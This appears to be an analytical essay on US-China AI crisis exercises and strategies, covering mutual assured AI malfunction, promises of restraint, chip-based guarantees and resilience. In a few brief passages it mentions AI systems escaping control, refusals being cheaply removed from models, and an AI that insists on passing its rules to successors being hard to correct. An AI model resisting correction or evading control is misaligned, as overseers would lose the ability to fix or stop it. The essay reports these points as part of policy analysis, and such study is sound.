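No organizer appears to have published results from a 2026 AI crisis exercise with Chinese players. On July 21, CSIS ran a cyber exercise in which members of the US House of Representatives played Washington and an AI agent played Beijing. The lawmakers had to decide which networks to defend first and whether moving American forces would deter China or worsen the crisis, according to Defense One (2026). According to CSIS's *Red Kraken*, the agent concentrated on West Coast ports in the first move and disrupted them for three to five days. An agent can expose weak points in American defenses, but its choices are poor evidence of what Chinese leaders would do.

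Human stand-ins have a similar problem. The National Security Institute's own staff played China in a 2024 game about a Taiwan Strait crisis, according to the institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024).

In an American-funded simulation in the 2010s, the American team moved an aircraft carrier away from a dispute between China and the Philippines, hoping to reassure Beijing. The Chinese players were alarmed because they thought the carrier was now better placed to attack and harder to hit, as one of the organizers recounts in War on the Rocks' *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability*. An American standing in for China might well have taken the move as reassurance, as intended.

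Chinese experts have taken part in smaller exercises on AI. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) reports that unofficial US-China talks had used role-play about an algorithm's error. A scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing has suggested joint or parallel exercises on AI risks.

### What a better exercise would look like

These exercises are good at revealing the arguments officials might make and the information they would want. They cannot show how likely a crisis is, because the organizers create one every time. In the CSIS experiment, Purple State escalated no matter what the players did, so restraint could never succeed.

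The exercises also cannot reproduce real stakes. A player who recommends sabotage will not face the retaliation, which probably makes force look more attractive. But players are spared the public anger and political pressure that might push a real president toward force, so it is hard to say which way the results are biased overall.

Small samples make even a unanimous result hard to interpret. If all six groups in a RAND scenario had chosen force, the true share of similar groups that would do so could still be as low as about 61 percent. Counting individual players instead of groups would not solve this, because players in the same room influence each other.

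The instructions given to players in a crisis exercise may affect the outcome as much as the scenario does. War on the Rocks' *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* describes a game in which AI models played two nuclear-armed states in a border crisis. The models avoided war even after the researchers gave one side extra nuclear weapons, and used nuclear weapons only after the researchers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. The researchers ran the game only a few times, and people may behave differently, but anyone designing a game for human players should check whether the instructions have the same effect.

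A better experiment would vary the size of the rival's lead separately from how much the players know about it. Some groups would face a small lead and others a large one, and half the groups in each condition would get reliable information about its size. A similar crisis without advanced AI would serve as a baseline. Players would write down their choices before discussing them, and a live opponent would respond over several turns, so both restraint and force could have consequences.

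If a larger lead raised the share of groups choosing force from 30 to 70 percent, about 50 groups would usually be enough to detect the change. Detecting a rise from 40 to 60 percent would take nearly 200 groups. RAND has already run hundreds of games, so a test of this size is feasible, but RAND would have to repeat one scenario many times instead of spreading the runs over many scenarios. Its Breakwater game would be a natural choice because it already deals with attacks on a rival's AI.

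Chinese players would be the most valuable addition. Researchers in Beijing and Washington could run the same fictional scenario separately and compare the results, so Chinese players would not have to sit in the same room as Americans or reveal any secrets. RAND's method has already worked outside the United States. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) used it with 15 to 20 senior officials at a time in Germany, the Netherlands and France, as described in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*. Chinese officials might play cautiously if they thought their government was watching, so scholars and retired officers would probably give more candid answers.

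## Proposals to deter a rival's AI project by sabotage or to reassure it by restraint

Many players in RAND's Cyber Surprise exercise wanted to sabotage a Chinese AI system before they lost the chance. Some strategists think the threat of such sabotage could keep the peace, as long as every country knew that racing for dominance would provoke it. Others think the threat is more likely to start a war, and want the leading country to convince its rivals instead that it won't use AI to destroy them. No government has publicly adopted either approach. Threats of small-scale sabotage are believable, but carrying them out might do little to stop a project, and larger attacks could lead to nuclear war. Promises of restraint can't remove a rival's fear entirely, but they may reduce it enough to keep the peace.

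### How MAIM is supposed to work

In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, proposed mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). They argue that a state would find a rival's superintelligence intolerable because the rival could use it to dominate everyone else, or could lose control of it and endanger every country. A state that saw either outcome coming would disable the project before it succeeded. Since every government can foresee this response, in their view, none would dare to make an open bid for dominance.

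"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) already describes the relationship between the AI powers, because an AI project that threatens other countries is relatively easy to sabotage. The responses it predicts range from covert interference with a model's training to physical attacks on data centers. On this view, governments only have to recognize the situation and keep it from escalating, which doesn't require a signed agreement.

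The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed in return. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, objects that MAIM reverses this logic, because it depends on both sides being ready to strike first, whereas mutual assured destruction kept the peace because neither side could gain by doing so.

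### Delaney's odds

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang make both a prediction and a recommendation, and critics have sometimes confused the two. Delaney breaks the prediction into three claims and gives his odds for each, assuming that the United States is the country in the lead:

1. China would expect to lose almost all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence (70 percent).
2. If so, China would attack or sabotage American AI projects and delay them by at least six months (60 percent).
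3. If it did, the United States would back down rather than risk a world war (60 percent).

Multiplying these estimates gives about a 25 percent chance that MAIM would work as predicted, and a 17 percent chance that China would attack and the United States would not back down. For every three times the threat succeeded, it would fail about twice and leave two nuclear powers in open confrontation. The estimates are one researcher's guesses, but anyone who finds the first two claims likely and the third uncertain will get a similar result.

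The claims also depend on each other. Beijing is less likely to attack if it expects Washington to fight back, and Washington might never race openly if it expected an attack. MAIM would then have worked without any sabotage, though Washington would also have a reason to race in secret.

Delaney thinks that whether MAIM would be desirable depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how much a slower pace would improve the odds of making superintelligence safe, and how someone values a future shared with China compared with one that the United States dominates. A person who thinks rushing to build superintelligence would probably kill everyone might accept a considerable risk of war to slow its development.

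### Red lines that nobody can see

AI improves gradually, so it is harder to tell when a rival has crossed a threshold than when it has launched a nuclear strike. A Modern War Institute essay lists the difficulty of observing thresholds among the first limits of the comparison with nuclear weapons. The most natural red line is the point at which AI automates AI research and begins to speed up its own progress, but this would not happen on a single day. The United States could also add computing power in small steps, none of which would seem worth a war.

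Delaney gives two replies, drawing partly on an answer to critics by Hendrycks and Adam Khoja. The first is that unclear lines can still deter. Nobody knows exactly what a Russian jet would have to do for a NATO country to shoot it down, yet Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that NATO would never shoot. The second is that a state could reveal its line by starting with mild interference and escalating if the rival kept going.

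The comparison with jets is only partly convincing. Both sides can see where an aircraft is and where the border runs, but a government might not know how far its rival had got with AI, or be sure how far its own companies had. The existing AI incident channel is for reporting accidents, so it might not help to communicate a red line.

David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has examined what MAIM would have to change to meet the usual conditions for deterrence. One possible change is to set a limit that outsiders can observe, such as a maximum size for data centers. But a limit low enough to be safe would forbid many harmless commercial projects, and it would miss a breakthrough from better algorithms.

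### Dispersal, delay and escalation

In an early response to MAIM, the RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr argued that the threat of a large attack was not credible. As Mazarr recalls the argument, neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Delaney counters that computing power is still concentrated enough to damage fairly easily. They may both be right, because delaying a project for six months takes much less damage than ending it. But the threat gives developers a reason to spread out their computers or move them underground, so it would probably weaken over time.

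Delaney already doubted MAIM in 2025, when he and Peter Wildeford published *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work*. A later judgment of 25 percent is consistent with that title.

Sabotage that only delays a project has to be repeated. If each attack delayed the rival by six months, halting the project for ten years would take 20 attacks. If each attack had a 5 percent chance of starting a general war, the chance of at least one war would be 64 percent. MAIM is therefore much more plausible as a way to force negotiations than as a way to hold back a determined rival for good. Delaney suggests that the settlement could be a joint slowdown, which would be easier for Washington to accept because a China worried enough to attack would probably also be willing to limit its own AI.

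Secrecy creates a worse problem, because a country that reached superintelligence before its rival struck might be able to block the attack. Mazarr and his colleagues saw this as giving the leader a veto over the strategy. This possibility would also reward the country that hid its project best and moved fastest at the end. Delaney agrees that without good verification, a truce based on MAIM would tempt each side to break out first.

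Sabotage could escalate even if the attacker begins cautiously. Beijing could start with deniable interference and stop there if Washington offered to talk. But China has issued many "final warnings" that came to little, so Washington might assume it was bluffing. Because data centers also support banks, hospitals and parts of the armed forces, an attack on AI research could look like the start of a much bigger war.

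The RAND critics' most serious objection is that MAIM could cause the war it is meant to prevent. Each side would watch the other's laboratories obsessively for a moment that is hard to recognize, in what they called a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that states cannot trust a rival with superintelligence, so the danger exists whether or not anyone endorses MAIM. This reasonably defends MAIM as a prediction, but it doesn't justify adopting it as a policy. Armed forces would have to gain access to networks before any such attack, and a government that discovered the intrusion might think an attack had begun. This could lead to the constant mutual sabotage in Root's game model.

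Delaney notes that to make MAIM safer, its supporters might also want data centers in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people, and less than the best possible cybersecurity, so that rivals could see what was going on. But Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also want to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists, and it is hard to leave a laboratory open to Chinese spies while keeping everyone else out.

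### Stokes's proposal to prepare for a Chinese breakthrough

MAIM's critics mostly worry about an American lead. Jacob Stokes considered a Chinese lead in the CNAS report published on August 27, 2026. He recommended that Washington run an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and that it prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China develops it first. He also recommended better ways to track progress toward AGI, and diplomatic channels with allies and China that cover AGI.

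Stokes accepts that American models are ahead, but thinks China could surprise the United States, perhaps through its work on robots. At an online event on September 3, he said the Pentagon and the National Security Agency should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify extreme measures, including military strikes on Chinese data centers, possibly before China had AGI.

He wrote that cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation, but acknowledged that missiles and bombs would be "the most dangerous" option, according to TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*. Planners would have to consider the risk of a general war. He thought China's record of taking American technology would justify stealing AGI from China, but warned that American intelligence agencies had not been organized for that kind of theft for decades.

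That article's headline goes well beyond a recommendation to hold an exercise. But not all the criticism was based on headlines. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight in Washington, said that attacking data centers because of how China might use them later would be "the height of recklessness".

Chinese media reacted more strongly. Global Times' *Military strikes on China's data centers* called talk of attacking civilian infrastructure indistinguishable from terrorism. It stressed that Kurt Campbell, a founder of CNAS, had later coordinated White House policy on the region, and warned that such ideas could become official policy. The news site Guancha accused the report of pushing technological competition toward armed conflict. The two governments still held the first session of their AI dialogue later that month.

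Planning an exercise is reasonable, since officials who have never thought about the question might make a worse decision in a real crisis. But Chinese readers can easily take a think tank's public discussion of strikes as a sign of what Washington intends. The argument for strikes also applies equally to China. TechRadar asks whether China would be justified in bombing American data centers, and on present evidence China has more reason than the United States to fear being left behind.

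Theft is the least dangerous of Stokes's options. Copying a rival's system would narrow the gap without destroying anything, so the victim would have less reason to retaliate and the thief less reason to attack. But theft might not be enough for China, which would still have far less computing power than the United States to run what it stole.

### Why promises of restraint are hard to believe

Restraint means convincing a rival that one would not use superior AI to threaten its survival. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Liam Patell and Oliver Guest work out how the United States might do this. Under their proposal, Washington could keep racing and keep its lead, but it would give up the option of using that lead to destroy another state, in return for a lower risk that the other state attacks first. The United States sometimes made a similar trade during the Cold War, when it designed nuclear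 forces for stability rather than for winning a nuclear war.

One risk to a promise of this kind is that penalties that matter now might not matter once the United States was far stronger. Patell and Guest call this the power-shift problem, and it is known in bargaining theory as the commitment problem. A deposit of $1 trillion would be about 3 percent of a year's American output today, but only 0.3 percent if AI made the economy ten times larger.

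Their other worry, the type-shift problem, is that intentions change, so even perfect knowledge of what American leaders want today would not show what they will want later. Voters might elect a more aggressive president, or the same president might become more aggressive as domination came within reach.

### What a costly signal can prove

Governments often try to show their intentions by making a sacrifice that an insincere government would not make. Patell and Guest adapt a model of Fearon's to test whether such a signal would work for AI. In the model, one state is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage, and its rival doesn't know whether it is restrained or aggressive. The rival sees the signal and then decides whether to attack before the other state gains its advantage.

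Suppose that dominating the rival would be worth 10 to an aggressive government and nothing to a restrained one, and that a preventive war would cost either of them 3. A restrained government would pay up to 3 for a signal that prevented the war. An aggressive one would pay up to 13, because it would avoid the war and still collect its 10 later. The aggressive government would therefore match any payment the restrained one was willing to make. The rival could not tell them apart by money spent in advance, or by an expense that continues for years whatever the government does.

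A penalty for breaking the promise works better, because a government that keeps its word never incurs it. In this example the penalty would have to be at least 10. Public opinion is unlikely to impose one that large. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to China, especially if doing so seemed to benefit the United States, and foreign governments would have little power left to punish anyone.

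Patell and Guest therefore look at deposits that the United States would lose if it broke its word. The United States could house a large number of AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If it attacked China, the host could seize or destroy the chips. The deposit would never need to be returned, since the United States could leave the chips there indefinitely and still benefit from them. But the deposit would have to be enormous, and a country with overwhelming military power might take it back by force. The host would have to be able to destroy the chips quickly, so that the United States could save them only by attacking the host and China at the same time.

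They also consider punishments that start automatically, such as a switch that cuts power to a country's military data centers if it launches a first strike. The nearest precedent is the "snapback" in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which restored UN sanctions unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany triggered it in 2025, but Russia and China refused to recognize the result. Sanctions that return automatically still need other states to enforce them. A physical switch would avoid that problem, but it could go off by mistake or because an enemy had faked evidence of a strike.

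### Removing the option to attack

A state could reassure its rival completely by making itself unable to attack, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. One version is the rule against overthrowing foreign governments that Delaney suggests building into AI. Another is AI that lacks the most threatening abilities, such as designing new superweapons.

It is difficult to prove that no secret systems exist. Nobody can yet make an AI system refuse reliably, and anyone with access to a model can often remove its refusals cheaply. Even a trustworthy AI might invent something for peaceful reasons that the armed forces could later turn into a weapon. A system that insisted on passing its rules on to its successors would also be hard to correct if the rules were wrong, which many safety researchers want to avoid.

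Guarantees could also apply to weapons. In 1987 the engineer Eric Drexler described "active shields", weapons that can only be used for defense. A missile that fired only after an enemy attack would need software to determine whether an attack had happened, and both sides would have an incentive to fool it. A missile that disabled itself on entering another country's airspace would only need to track its location, so it would be much easier to trust. Either kind would reassure China only if such weapons made up a large part of the American arsenal.

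The United States could begin with more ordinary steps:

- Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into a model specification, the document that sets out how a model should behave. The government could add public procedures for changing it.
- The president could appoint officials with a record of caution about using force.
- Congress could require the president to consult it before a first strike. It would have to draft the law carefully. A 2014 bill covered combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, and an attack by AI systems might do neither.
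- Congress could also close loopholes in the rules on covert action, which can let a president keep an operation from most members of the intelligence committees indefinitely.

Regular diplomacy would support all of this. A government can easily give private assurances it doesn't mean, so they are weak evidence on their own, but frequent meetings give each side new evidence of whether the other's intentions have changed.

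### When partial reassurance is enough

No combination of these steps would satisfy a government that was certain that the United States wanted to destroy it and was about to become all-powerful. Patell and Guest think real governments will be much less certain. China might doubt that AI can bring a decisive strategic advantage, that the United States is on course to get one, or that it would use one to destroy China. Each doubt reduces how much reassurance Washington has to provide.

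Suppose China rates the harm of being destroyed at 100 and the harm of a preventive war at 30. It should attack only if it thinks its chance of being destroyed is above 30 percent. If it puts the three possibilities at 70, 70 and 80 percent, the chance that all three hold is 39 percent, and it attacks. Washington could prevent this by lowering the last figure from 80 to 60 percent, which reduces the combined chance to 29 percent, even though China would still think the United States more likely than not to abuse its position. If China were certain of the first two, Washington would have to get the last figure below 30 percent, which would be much harder.

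Restraint might also backfire. A new American law on AI-designed weapons could suggest that such weapons were close. If the law raised each of the first two figures from 70 to 80 percent but reduced the last to 60, the combined figure would be 38 percent, almost what it was before. Patell and Guest acknowledge this risk but think the benefits would probably outweigh it. Washington could reduce the risk by acting before there was any breakthrough to reveal.

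If China expected to catch up within a few years, it might only need reassurance that the United States would behave well until then.

### Guarantees built into chips

Special hardware could make some limits verifiable. The best-known proposal, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, would put a small secure processor next to each AI chip. The processor would check that a computing job followed agreed rules before letting the chip run it, and a sealed case would disable the chip if anyone tampered with it. Two countries could then agree to limit, for example, the computing power that goes into one model, without opening their laboratories to each other.

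The designers think the device might take several years to develop, and chips already in use would not have it. If the world's stock of chips doubled each year and every new chip carried the device, the older chips would still make up an eighth of the total after three years.

Building trust in devices that limit computing jobs could take longer than engineering them. In July 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over suspicions that its H20 chips contained a hidden way to track them or shut them down, which Nvidia denied. China would also need to inspect the chips in American data centers to be reassured of American restraint. Even then, these devices cannot detect whether a permitted model is being used to design a medicine or a weapon.

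Hardware is therefore better suited to keeping two countries roughly level than to proving good intentions. Patell and Guest treat keeping them level as a separate strategy, because it would prevent a decisive advantage from arising rather than rely on a promise not to use one. This strategy could also give MAIM the visible red line it lacks.

### Resilience

Mazarr combines restraint with protection in a strategy he calls "Resilient Equilibrium". The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would also improve its intelligence about the other's progress, keep investing to avoid falling far behind, and protect its AI facilities and wider society against attack. He considers this protection the most important measure, because a country that can absorb an attack and retaliate gives its rival little reason to try one.

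He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, sooner in some fields than in others, and he thinks new discoveries will take years to become factories and weapons. If so, no single moment would give one country the chance to dominate. He worries more about a series of smaller disasters, such as a terrorist using AI to make a pathogen or a system escaping control, which attacks on a rival's data centers would not prevent.

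If Mazarr is wrong about the pace of AI progress, the strategy would be much less effective, because a promise not to attack is easy to break when survival seems to be at stake. He admits that beliefs matter as much as reality, but he expects gradual progress to be obvious enough to calm leaders. If progress were sudden, protection would still help by making a hasty attack less likely to succeed.

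In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose a strategy that relies even less on trust, because Washington could begin it without persuading Beijing of anything. They want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to develop defenses against an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons. The aim is to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes, rather than to win the race or slow it. Their inspiration is the set of developments that stabilized the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War.

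Rideout addresses American fears better than Chinese ones. If Beijing expected the United States to dominate it, tougher American data centers would make sabotage less attractive but would not make China's future look safer. Good defenses against Chinese weapons might even look like preparation for an American attack, as missile defenses do. Frelinger and Mueller's strategy would be more stabilizing if China adopted a similar one.

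### What each approach needs to be true

| | MAIM | Restraint | Resilience |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a state has to believe | Racing would provoke an effective attack | The leader would not destroy it | Attacking would achieve little |
| What it has to be able to observe | How close its rival is to superintelligence | Limits on the leader's AI, weapons or behavior | How well protected the rival's AI is |
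| Most favorable conditions | A few large, exposed data centers | Doubt that AI will bring dominance | Slow and uneven progress |
| Worst failure | A mistaken attack starts a war | The leader breaks its promise | The weaker side attacks anyway out of fear |

A very fast breakthrough would be bad for all three proposals because it could leave too little time to sabotage the project, build trust, or protect anything still exposed. MAIM is the only one that can cause a war when carried out as intended, so it needs the strongest evidence, but the evidence for it is weak. If Perry World House's contributors are right that a disarming strike will remain very difficult, China's nuclear weapons already give it some reassurance.

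Resilience and restraint are compatible, but MAIM conflicts with both. Protecting data centers weakens the threat of sabotage, and a government that plans to sabotage its rival's laboratories will have trouble persuading that rival of its good intentions.

Nobody has tried these strategies on AI, but India and Pakistan have made a promise similar to the one Mazarr proposes. In 1988 they agreed not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, and they have exchanged lists of those facilities every January since 1992, including after periods of fighting. Neither country trusts the other, and the agreement has no inspections. A US-China version would be harder to write, because private companies own most of the data centers and a list of the important ones would also identify targets.
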